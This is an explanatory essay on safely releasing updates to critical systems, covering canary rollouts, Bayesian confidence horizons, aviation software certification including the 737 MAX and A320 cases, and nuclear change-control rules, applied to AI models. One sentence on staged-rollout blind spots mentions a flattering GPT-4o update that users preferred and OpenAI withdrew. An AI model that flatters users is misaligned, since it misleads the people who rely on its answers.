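A careful rollout begins with shadow running. The service sends a copy of each live request to the new version, but users still receive the old version's answer, and engineers compare the two. The new version handles real requests without being able to harm anyone, so this step could safely reveal even a catastrophic fault. Shadow running works less well for a model that takes actions, because the shadow copy must not really send an email or delete a file. Engineers have to simulate the result of each action, and after a few steps the simulation may differ greatly from real use.

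In the next stage, the canary, the service sends a small share of live traffic, often around 1%, to the new version and acts on its answers. It should choose the canary users at random and compare them with users of the old version over the same hours. Staff and volunteers are easier to recruit but may never make the unusual requests that trigger a rare fault.

If the canary looks healthy, the developer expands it in steps, such as 5%, 25% and then all traffic, and waits at each step to see whether problems appear.

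Before the rollout begins, engineers choose measures such as error rates or user complaints and set a limit for each. At every step, software halts the expansion if the new version exceeds a limit, so nobody has to argue for delay on launch day. The limits have to allow for chance. If 1 in 10,000 requests goes wrong in the old version, a million requests should produce about 100 failures, give or take 10. A new version that is 10% worse would produce about 110, which engineers could easily mistake for bad luck.

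The last resort is a rollback, which is fast if the old version is still running and can read any data the new one has stored. It protects later users, but it cannot recall an email the model has already sent.

### What a canary can detect

Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day and sends 1% of them, or one million, to the canary. The expected number of failures is the failure rate *q* times the number of requests *n*, and the chance of at least one is again 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

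| Failure rate | Expected in canary per day | Chance canary has at least one in a day | Expected per day at full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 1 |

The canary works very well for common faults. The fault in CrowdStrike's July 2024 update, which crashed millions of computers, would have shown up within minutes. But a one-day canary misses a 1-in-10-million failure nine times out of ten, and full traffic then produces about ten of these failures a day. The canary would have to run for 30 days to have a 95% chance of catching one.

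Expanding a release in steps helps catch such failures before it reaches full traffic. A day each at 1%, 5% and 25% adds up to 31 million requests, which would include three failures on average and at least one about 95% of the time. Starting with a small share also limits the damage if engineers are slow to recognise the problem. If they take a week, full traffic would produce about 70 failures on average, while a 1% canary would produce fewer than one.

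Even one catastrophic failure is too many, so a canary release is useful only if the same fault also causes milder events that engineers recognise as warnings. If a fault causes 100 near misses for every catastrophe, and engineers stop the rollout at the first event of either kind, the chance that this event is the catastrophe is 1 in 101. If the fault gives no warning, the first event is the catastrophe, and a slower rollout only postpones it.

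### How much future use a clean record supports

When a canary release produces no failures, the developer has to decide how much further use that record justifies. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works this out for fleets of autonomous vehicles. It starts from the assessor's beliefs before operation began, since nobody would put a vehicle on the road without some reason to think it safe.

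Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such a prior belief with new evidence. It normally requires the assessor to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the beliefs the assessor can defend, and gives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

In the simplest version the assessor supplies one number, the probability *P* that the system has no dangerous fault at all. Otherwise it fails with some unknown probability *q* on each demand. After *n* demands without an accident, the probability of getting through another *m* is

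[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*n* + *m*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*n*].

The lower line is the chance of the clean record so far, and the upper line is the chance of that record continuing for *m* more demands. Since the assessor has no opinion about *q*, the method uses whichever value makes the fraction smallest. A system with a very high *q* would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a very low *q* would be unlikely to fail soon, so the worst value lies in between. (The assessor's remaining doubt could be spread over many values of *q*, but concentrating it on the single worst one always gives the lowest result.)

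Suppose *P* is 92% and the system has completed one million demands without an accident. For the next five million, the *q* that gives the highest risk is about 1 in 2.7 million. A system with that fault would have had a 69% chance of surviving the first million, so the clean record lowers the probability of a fault only from 8% to 5.7%. If the fault is there, it has an 84% chance of causing an accident in the next five million demands. Multiplying 5.7% by 84% gives a risk of 4.8%, so the assessor can be 95% confident of no accident in those five million demands.

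Bishop and colleagues call this amount of future operation the confidence horizon. With a 92% prior and a required confidence of 95%, it is five times the past operation, whether that was a thousand demands or a billion. The rule of three gives a much more pessimistic result because it leaves out the possibility that the system has no fault.

Most of the confidence in this example comes from the prior. If *P* is 82%, the horizon shrinks to the length of the past record, and if *P* is 50%, it shrinks to a fifth of that. An assessor who wants 99% confidence over a period five times as long as the past record needs a prior of 98%.

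Catastrophic failures require far more. The earlier target for ten years of weekly releases was a risk below about 1 in 52,000 per release. A clean record removes only about two-fifths of the prior risk when the future period is five times as long as the past one. To meet that target, a developer would have to believe from the start, based on design and testing, that the chance of a dangerous fault was no more than about 1 in 30,000.

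### Why faster expansion shortens the horizon

The horizon is five times the past amount of operation, so a larger fleet reaches it sooner. With a constant number of vehicles, two months without an accident support another ten months of operation. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time. The total at the horizon is six times the present total (the past plus five times as much), so the fleet reaches it when the elapsed time has grown by a factor of √6, or about 2.45. That is only another 1.45 times the time elapsed so far.

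After five years of such growth, the fleet has a horizon of 7.2 years. If the manufacturer then doubles production, the horizon falls to 5.8 years, and if it quadruples production, to 4.5. The horizon falls because more vehicles use up the same allowance sooner, not because each vehicle is more dangerous. If there are still no accidents, the horizon returns to 7.2 years about three years after production quadruples.

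A jump in traffic has a much greater effect. Thirty clean days at 1% of traffic would support another 150 days at 1%, but only a day and a half at full traffic.

Gradual expansion avoids this problem. Bishop and colleagues give an example in which the assessor is 80% sure that the accident rate is very low and requires 90% confidence during road tests. Under these assumptions, past operation supports three times as much future operation. One vehicle drives for a month, then three vehicles for a month, then nine, with each expansion supported by the operation before it. Together they complete 13 vehicle-months, which support another 39, or 4.3 months for the nine vehicles.

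That example replaces "no fault" with a very low accident rate, because nobody could plausibly claim that a complex machine-learning system has no dangerous fault. The substitution is safe only for a short early period. An assessor who starts with only a bound of 1 in 1,000 per demand would still have that bound after a billion accident-free demands, unless other evidence improved it. A large language model would also need this weaker claim, and its developer would have to find evidence for the low rate.

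The calculation also assumes that future demands will be like past ones, so driving in summer cannot support a claim about winter. A single accident removes all the confidence built up so far. The authors think this is reasonable in early operation, when an accident would be a strong warning, but they say the method is inadequate once the fleet is so large that it is bound to have some accidents even if it is acceptably safe.

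### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, start from the same difficulty. Only large-scale use can show whether a self-driving car is safe enough, but the developer is supposed to know this beforehand. They imagine a company that collects 100 million miles of road data, uses it to simulate ten billion miles, and then tests its cars for ten million miles on real roads. An event that occurs once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the data, and extra simulation will not reliably produce it. There may also be many different events this rare, so cars in service could encounter one or another of them quite often.

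Their solution is to accept a reasonable expectation of safety in place of proof, on four conditions. The developer must:

- test and analyse the car as far as is practicable;
- follow established engineering standards wherever they exist;
- monitor the cars in service and act on near misses, without waiting for crashes;
- maintain a culture in which people put safety first and report problems openly.

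Koopman and Wagner explicitly reject setting a low standard at launch on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs. They also reject releasing a car that the developer suspects is unsafe and waiting for fatal crashes to confirm the suspicion. So their position doesn't support a company that uses "we will learn from deployment" as a reason to test less.

This is a good argument for cars. Human drivers already kill people, so waiting for certainty also leads to deaths, and their accident rate provides a standard for comparison. A single crash, though terrible, leaves time to correct the rest of the fleet. The argument is weaker for failures that could kill thousands of people at once, because the first one may do more harm than monitoring could ever prevent. The third condition relies on near misses, which Koopman and Wagner expect to help when they are much more common than losses.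 For a new kind of AI failure, nobody knows in advance whether near misses will be that common, or which events to count as near misses.

### Failures that a staged rollout misses

Some failures may appear only after every waiting period has ended. If a model writes code with a security flaw and an attacker exploits it six months later, the canary release will have shown no problem. Returning to the old model then doesn't remove the flaw from programs that already contain it.

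Other failures go undetected by the people and measures meant to catch them. A user who receives bad medical advice may believe it and give it a high rating. Users may even prefer the faulty version, as some did with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Attackers can also search for a rare fault and trigger it repeatedly, so the failure rate measured among ordinary users in the canary does not apply to them.

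Rollback cannot undo irreversible failures. A developer can reduce their number by limiting what the new version may do during the early steps, for example by requiring human approval before it deletes data or moves money. But then the canary tests only the restricted version. Lifting the restriction is another update, and the canary's clean record may not cover the new behaviour.

Frequent updates cause the same difficulty on a larger scale. Like the rule of three, the confidence horizon of Bishop and colleagues applies only while the system stays the same, unless the developer can show that a change did not make it less safe. Under the assumptions of the 92% example, a week without an accident at steady traffic justifies 95% confidence in that version for five more weeks, but a developer that releases weekly replaces the version just as those five weeks begin.

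## How aviation controls changes to critical systems

A staged rollout depends on operational evidence, and each new version has almost none. People who trust only design rules and change control want most of the evidence gathered before release, an approach civil aviation has applied to software for decades.

### Severity classes

An aircraft maker first lists the ways each function could fail, called failure conditions, and sorts them into classes by their worst effects. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets a limit for each class.

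| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
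| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from the British certification of Concorde. In the 1960s the British regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. It therefore limited the combined probability of all catastrophic system failures to 1 in 10 million per hour. Adding up the probability of every such failure was impractical, so the regulator assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, 1 in a billion per hour.

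This limit is less strict for a large fleet than it sounds. Suppose 6,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, 18 million hours in total. One failure condition exactly at the limit would cause a catastrophe about once in 56 years, but a hundred such conditions would cause nearly two a year. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen. It has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed with them, together with the other rules, have proved acceptably safe in service.

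### No single failure

The most important of those other rules is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The designer must assume that any one component, however reliable, can fail on any flight, and must ensure that the aircraft survives.

This usually requires an independent backup. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in a thousand comes from a cause that disables both, they will fail together about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the limit. The FAA therefore treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Its list of possible common causes includes leaking fluids, a sensor that feeds several systems, and errors in requirements or design. A second computer running the same program may protect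 against a broken chip, but not against a mistake in the program.

A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. At Three Mile Island, the closed valves had disabled the emergency water supply before anyone needed it. The FAA wants designers to remove hidden failures where practical. Where they can't, one accepted method is to check the backup often enough that its failure rate multiplied by the time between checks stays below 1 in 1,000. A monitor that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours. If the part it guards fails once in a million hours, the chance of both failing stays at about 1 in a billion per hour.

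### Why software has levels instead of failure rates

Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by watching many identical pumps wear out, but software faults don't develop through wear. Testing cannot show a failure rate as low as 1 in a billion, and the FAA accepts that it may be impossible to list all the possible states of a complex system, let alone test them.

Developers provide evidence that their development process finds and removes errors. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. It assigns software a level based on the worst failure the software could contribute to.

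| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives to meet | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within a decision, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No minimum |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No minimum |

The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, code, testing and record-keeping. Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do many of the checks.

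The Level A coverage rule keeps testing thorough but feasible. Suppose a program lowers the nose only if conditions A, B and C are all true. Four tests are enough, out of eight possible combinations of true and false. One test has all three conditions true, and each of the other three has a different single condition false. Ten conditions joined this way would need 11 tests instead of 1,024.

These tests show that the developers have exercised the code, but the requirements may still be wrong. Level A also does not mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. The standard gives no failure rates for its levels and no method for predicting software reliability, because the existing methods were not trusted. Aviation therefore has a numerical target for each catastrophic failure condition but no numerical estimate of how likely the software is to meet it. Meeting Level A may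 be a good reason to believe that the risk is low, but it does not strictly bound the risk.

### Change impact analysis

When developers alter approved software, they use change impact analysis to determine which of the old evidence still applies. They trace the altered requirement into the design and code, then look for other parts that use the same data, depend on the order of operations, or share memory and processor time. They must verify again whatever the change affects.

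Suppose a control program repeats its work every 20 milliseconds and normally finishes in 17. A developer adds a calculation that takes 4 milliseconds. Testing the calculation alone could show that it is correct, but would not reveal that the program now takes 21 milliseconds and causes another task to miss its deadline.

The aircraft maker must also examine how a change affects the whole aircraft. For any modification, the FAA expects at least an assessment of whether the existing safety analysis still holds. The outcome can range from a short statement that it does to a new plan for showing that the aircraft is safe.

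The method saves a lot of work when a change is truly small. But it also gives the maker a reason to describe a change as small, and it finds only the connections that somebody thinks to look for, so Perrow would expect it to miss some.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail.

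MCAS originally activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the acceleration were high. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds. The tail has to move further at low speeds to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the acceleration condition. After these changes, a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly.

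Boeing had classed unintended activation in normal flight as major, and it kept that classification when it enlarged the function. The rule against single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so Boeing could rely on one sensor. Boeing based the classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise the movement within seconds and counter it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated the sensor failure or the alarms it would cause. Key FAA certification engineers later told government inspectors that they had not known the function had been enlarged.

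On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA ordered Boeing and the airlines to give pilots instructions for such a failure. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people.

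Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and always leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

Existing rules would have required a different design if Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic. The accidents are therefore better evidence that the rules were applied weakly than that a rule was missing. That weakness is serious because classification comes first and determines how much scrutiny everything else receives. The FAA acknowledges that sorting failures by severity is "necessarily qualitative".

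After the crashes, Congress passed a law that led the FAA to ask for clearer records of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them. Applicants should also check that pilots will recognise a warning and can act in time. But the FAA still doesn't think anyone can calculate the probability of pilot error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload acceptable, the analysis may assume that the pilot responds correctly.

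### The Airbus A320 software withdrawal

The A320 incident involved a different kind of mistake, because the checks on a software update missed a known hazard. Two elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs, help control the aircraft's pitch and roll. One can take over from the other, and five other flight-control computers work alongside them, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025).

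On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The French investigation agency BEA reports in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the autopilot corrected the drop after four or five seconds, and that it probably happened as control switched between the elevator aileron computers (ELACs). The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, according to the NTSB account reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive.

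Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) attributes this vulnerability to a software update. EASA and the FAA both issued emergency orders the same day. Airlines had to replace the new version, L104, with the earlier L103+ before an affected aircraft could carry passengers again.

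About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, roughly half the A320 family in service. Industry sources told RNZ (2025) that about two-thirds could return to the old software after a short grounding. ch-aviation understood that some older aircraft needed new hardware. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* soon reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change.

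FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes the withdrawn update as a protection against loss of control in flight. Returning to L103+ therefore removed that protection along with the new weakness.

Visual Approach, an aviation newsletter, soon challenged the solar radiation explanation because space-weather records showed unusually quiet solar activity on 30 October. But this kind of error can occur without a solar storm. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that a single cosmic ray or neutron can flip one bit of memory from 0 to 1 or back. He suspects that this happens often at cruising altitude and that most aircraft systems tolerate it.

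Daniels helped write DO-178C and worked on landing gear software for the Airbus A380. His team kept three copies of each critical value, one of them with every bit reversed. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the difference and restore the value from the others. Another defence is to have three computers make the same calculation and outvote one that disagrees. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not check and that the software did not protect well enough, but he stresses that this is a guess because Airbus has not published the cause.

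The NTSB's preliminary report, which AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* dates to 29 January 2026, identified a concern with the ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor and left the investigation open. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July, also calls the malfunction a "possible contributing factor". The directive keeps the ban on L104 but permits suitable later versions as well as L103+. EASA's worst case is an elevator movement violent enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength.

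So the approval process let through an update that, on EASA's assessment, could have destroyed an aircraft. The measures that limit harm worked better. The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the movement, the crew landed safely, and investigators traced a brief upset to a suspect version of the software within a month. But if the 6,000 aircraft flew eight hours a day, they completed about 1.4 million flight hours between the incident and the withdrawal, and the fault could have recurred during any of them.

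### Downer's explanation of airliner safety

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer offers a different explanation for aviation's good record. He accepts that airliners are extraordinarily reliable but denies that tests and calculations could have established this in advance, because engineers can never be sure that a test reproduces everything that matters in service. He thinks engineers succeed because they change designs slowly, accumulate an enormous number of flight hours on them, and study each accident. A new airliner is safe largely because it closely resembles older ones whose weaknesses engineers have discovered and corrected.

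The FAA's guidance partly supports him. It allows an applicant to use service experience to show that a severe failure is sufficiently improbable, if the design and operating conditions are closely similar. The FAA also defends its numerical limits by citing their results in service.

Concorde fits Downer's argument. It was a radical design, only 14 aircraft entered airline service, and it flew far fewer hours than ordinary jets. It had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a crash killed 113 people and gave it a much worse fatal accident rate per flight than common airliners. But one crash is too few to estimate a rate precisely, and Concorde differed from other jets in many ways besides novelty.

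The A320 is a harder case for him. It entered service in 1988 as the first airliner to use digital computers for all its main flight controls, and it had three fatal crashes in under four years. Investigators mainly blamed how crews flew the aircraft and used its automation. The A320 family became one of the most widely used in the world, with a good safety record. Large changes can therefore succeed, although the early crashes suggest that people may die while crews learn to use a new design safely.

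The 737 MAX shows that a familiar design does little to make a new part safe. The first 737 had flown more than fifty years before the crashes, and most of the aircraft's long record had nothing to do with MCAS. A defender of Downer could reply that this supports his argument, because the dangerous part was the new one. But deciding which parts of an old record apply to a new design requires the engineering judgement he distrusts.

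Even aviation's service record doesn't provide a direct statistical bound on the failure rate of one design. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in a billion per hour takes three billion hours without the failure. The imaginary fleet of 6,000 aircraft would need 167 years to fly that many hours. Combining records from many types shortens this, but only if the types are similar enough in the ways that affect the failure.

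Downer is probably right that slow change contributes to safety, because it gives people time to find weaknesses and keeps more of their knowledge valid. We can't tell from the historical cases how much it contributes, because regulation, training and redundant design improved over the same decades. If he is mostly right, an AI company that copied aviation's procedures but replaced its model every month would miss much of the benefit.

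### What carries over to machine learning

Severity classes and the rule against single failures carry over best to learned models, because they concern a failure's effects more than how a component works inside. A designer can assume that a learned model will give the worst possible answer, then design the rest of the system so that this answer alone cannot cause a catastrophe. The protection might be a strict limit on the model's commands or an independent check on its output, as in runtime assurance.

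DO-178C is much harder to apply to neural networks. In ordinary software, a developer can point to the lines of code that implement a requirement. A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, and no particular weight corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise the runway in rain". Code coverage is also a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested, because the program that runs it mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions. A few images can exercise nearly every line while leaving almost all of the network's possible behaviour untested.

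EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning therefore adds "learning assurance". The developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the training and test data represent them, and checks that the model performs well on new data and remains stable when its inputs change slightly. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not more advanced automation. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI, which builds on this work.

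The 2024 guidance also covers only models that are frozen when EASA approves them and cannot keep learning in service. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE adopted a similar limit in their joint work on a development standard, ARP6983/ED-324. The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap likewise separates models that have finished learning from those that continue to learn during use.

A developer can still update a frozen model by training a new version on the ground and seeking approval for it, just as Airbus can replace ELAC software. But change impact analysis loses much of its value, because developers can't trace the effects of new weights to a few functions and keep the old tests for the rest. Unless the developer has another way to limit the change, it is safest to assume that the whole model needs to be verified again. That might be practical once a year for a runway detector, but it would be very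 hard every few weeks for a large language model.

The breadth of the model's task may matter even more than the model's size. The FAA notes that even a complex system can have failures that are easy to list. Its example is equipment that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind, which can give a false alert, give misleading information, or lose the ability to predict. A language model that only drafts maintenance summaries for an engineer to check might have a similarly short list. Aviation's method begins with a complete list of failure conditions, and nobody knows how to write one for a general assistant that can write code, send messages and operate other software.

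## How nuclear power limits the risk added by each change

Aviation regulators set a separate limit for each catastrophic failure condition, whereas nuclear engineers estimate the total accident frequency for a whole plant by adding up the frequencies of all the accident sequences they can identify. They can then calculate how much a proposed change would add to that total. An AI developer that could do the same could directly limit the risk added by each update. But nuclear regulators don't rely on the calculation alone, because they expect it to leave something out.

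### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means having several protective layers, so that no single failure leads to disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes four layers in *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174, 2018). The plant's design should make dangerous events rare. If one happens, safety systems should prevent damage to the reactor core. If the core melts, the containment should hold in the radioactive material. If some escapes, a site far from large towns, together with shelter and evacuation, should protect the public.

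Like an aircraft's backup channels, these layers need to be independent of one another. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the power grid. Emergency generators started, but within an hour a tsunami flooded most of them and much of the electrical equipment. Three reactors then melted down. The earthquake and tsunami also damaged roads and telephone lines, which made evacuation harder. When one cause disables several protective layers at once, as it did here, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

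The NRC values defence in depth particularly as protection against unforeseen failures. An analyst can't include an unknown failure in a calculation, but a containment may work whatever made the core melt. A company that proposes a change to its plant must therefore consider the effect on each layer, and may not use the calculated risk as its only evidence that the layers remain balanced. The NRC also discourages companies from relying too much on procedures to make up for weaker equipment. If a company replaced an automatic pump with an instruction to start one by hand, the calculated risk might stay the same, but safety would then depend on someone acting correctly in an emergency.

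### Calculating the frequency of core damage

Probabilistic risk assessment is a method for estimating how often accidents will happen and how severe they will be. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, traces the method's logic to the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century. The landmark assessment was the Reactor Safety Study. Its 1974 draft included the estimates of small coolant leaks that the Three Mile Island investigators later cited.

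Analysts first list initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a loss of grid power, that could lead to core damage if nothing responded. They then estimate how often each one occurs, using records from many plants where possible.

For each initiating event, analysts draw an event tree. The tree splits at every safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and another for failure. Each path through the tree is a possible accident sequence. Its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch along the path.

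Analysts estimate the chance that a safety system fails with a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to its causes. Suppose a pump delivers no water if its motor fails to start (6 times in 1,000), if someone has left its valve closed (3 in 1,000) or if it has no power (1 in 1,000). Any one of these causes is enough, so analysts add their probabilities and get about 1 in 100. When a failure requires several independent causes at once, they multiply the probabilities.

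The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all accident sequences that damage the core. Analysts can follow those sequences further to find the large early release frequency, which is the frequency of accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

### Two pumps with a common cause

Imagine an event that happens 0.1 times a year, or once a decade on average. Two pumps respond, and either can protect the core. Each fails once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, the core damage frequency is

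0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year,

or once in 100,000 years.

Now suppose that 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a faulty batch of parts or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. The chance of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The chance that both pumps fail for separate reasons is (0.95 × 0.01)², or about 0.00009. The total is about 0.00059, so core damage occurs about once in 17,000 years, roughly six times as often as before.

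Adding a third identical pump would barely help if the shared causes disable all three. Core damage would then occur once in 20,000 years, compared with once in ten million years if all failures were independent. Buying the two original pumps from different makers might help more. If that lowered the portion of pump failures with shared causes from 5% to 1%, core damage would occur about once in 50,000 years.

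The shared portion is hard to measure. If a plant tested both pumps every month, they would fail together only about once in 140 years. The NRC therefore keeps a database of common-cause failures from many plants, although pumps at different plants may differ in important ways.

### Changes a plant may make without approval

US law lets a nuclear plant make many changes without asking the NRC first. The rule is section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 10 CFR 50.59. It appears in the eCFR as *Changes, tests, and experiments*. The operator compares the proposed change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it should withstand. The operator needs a licence amendment if the change would:

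- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident covered by the report;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
- make possible a type of accident that the report does not cover;
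- make possible an equipment malfunction with a result that the report does not cover;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
- depart from the method of analysis that the report uses to show that the plant is safe.

A change to the technical specifications in the licence also needs approval.

The criteria for new types of accident and malfunction don't allow even a "minimal" increase. An operator may accept a slightly higher chance of a known accident, but the analysis behind the licence doesn't cover a new type. The last criterion keeps an operator from making a riskier plant look safe by switching to a more favourable calculation. An operator may still change the details of a method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or use another method the NRC has approved for the purpose.

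When an operator makes a change without NRC approval, it must record why approval was not needed, and it must report these changes to the NRC at least every two years. If the operator misclassifies a change, as Boeing did with MCAS, the NRC might not find out for two years unless an inspector notices first.

The rule was stricter before its 1999 revision. According to an NRC document on the revision, operators had withdrawn some beneficial changes to avoid the burden of seeking an amendment. Strict change control can therefore make a plant less safe if it delays repairs and improvements along with risky changes.

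The 1999 revision allowed minimal increases, but "minimal" was hard to define. NRC staff proposed that a change could increase an accident's consequences by at most 10% of the remaining distance to the regulatory guideline value, with a further cap for particular accidents. Suppose the guideline allows a radiation dose of 100 units and the calculated dose is 50. The first change could add 5 units. The next could add only 4.5, because the operator measures it against the plant as already changed. Ignoring the cap, seven such changes would use up just over half of the original margin, and 22 would use up 90%, although none would cross the limit. In 1999, the NRC's reactor safety advisory committee objected that the staff had not sufficiently justified the 10% figure and asked how to manage incremental changes.

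### Limits on added risk

Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies to changes that do need approval, when the operator supports its request with a risk assessment. The NRC compares the calculated increase in core damage frequency with these thresholds:

| Increase per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1 million | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
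| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is reasonably certain to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The thresholds for large early releases are ten times stricter, and a change must meet both sets. It must also comply with existing regulations (unless the operator has asked for an exemption), preserve defence in depth and leave enough safety margin. The operator must then monitor the change's effects. The NRC treats the thresholds as approximate and examines requests more closely as they approach one.

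In the two-pump example, suppose a cheaper maintenance schedule would raise each pump's failure probability by 3%, from 1 in 100 to 1.03 in 100. If the analyst assumes the pumps fail independently, core damage frequency rises by 0.6 in a million per year, and the NRC will consider the change without knowing the plant's total core damage frequency. If 5% of each pump's failure probability comes from shared causes, the rise is about 2 in a million per year, and the operator must show that the total is low enough. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore lead the analyst to underestimate a change's risk and the NRC to scrutinize the change less.

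An operator can combine several changes in one request, so that a reduction in risk from one offsets an increase from another. But the NRC won't accept a higher risk of fairly likely accidents in exchange for a lower risk of unlikely ones, such as those caused by earthquakes. Risk estimates for unlikely accidents are usually more uncertain, so the reduction might not be real.

The NRC acknowledges that it could have allowed larger increases in risk, but it chose not to because the calculations are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry.

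### Why small increases need to be added up

If a plant makes 100 changes that each add one in a million per year to its risk, together they add one in 10,000 per year. Each change is small enough for the NRC to consider without a calculation of the plant's total risk, but their sum equals the NRC's benchmark for that total. Under the guide, decision-makers should therefore track the cumulative effect of changes, including any that reduce risk.

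The example with 100 changes also shows why a rate of risk differs from the risk per release. The earlier table of release risks assumed that a version's risk ends when the next version replaces it, but an added core damage frequency lasts as long as the change does. If a plant made one such change at the start of every month for ten years, the added frequency would reach 1.2 in 10,000 per year, and the total added probability of core damage over the decade would be about 1 in 1,650. The next update may replace an AI model, but a new tool or permission can remain through many updates, so its risk accumulates in the same way.

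Regulatory Guide 1.174 doesn't cover changes that plants make on their own under 10 CFR 50.59. Those changes still count indirectly toward a plant's total risk, because the guide requires the risk assessment to represent the plant as it is, including earlier changes. But the assessment accounts for them only if analysts keep it up to date and it includes the parts of the plant that changed.

The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would connect the two procedures. An operator could show that a change causes only a minimal increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunctions by showing that core damage frequency and large early release frequency change only slightly. The operator would need a risk assessment that fully covers the change and that the NRC has already accepted for an earlier application. The operator would also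 have to preserve defence in depth and safety margins, and the other criteria would still apply.

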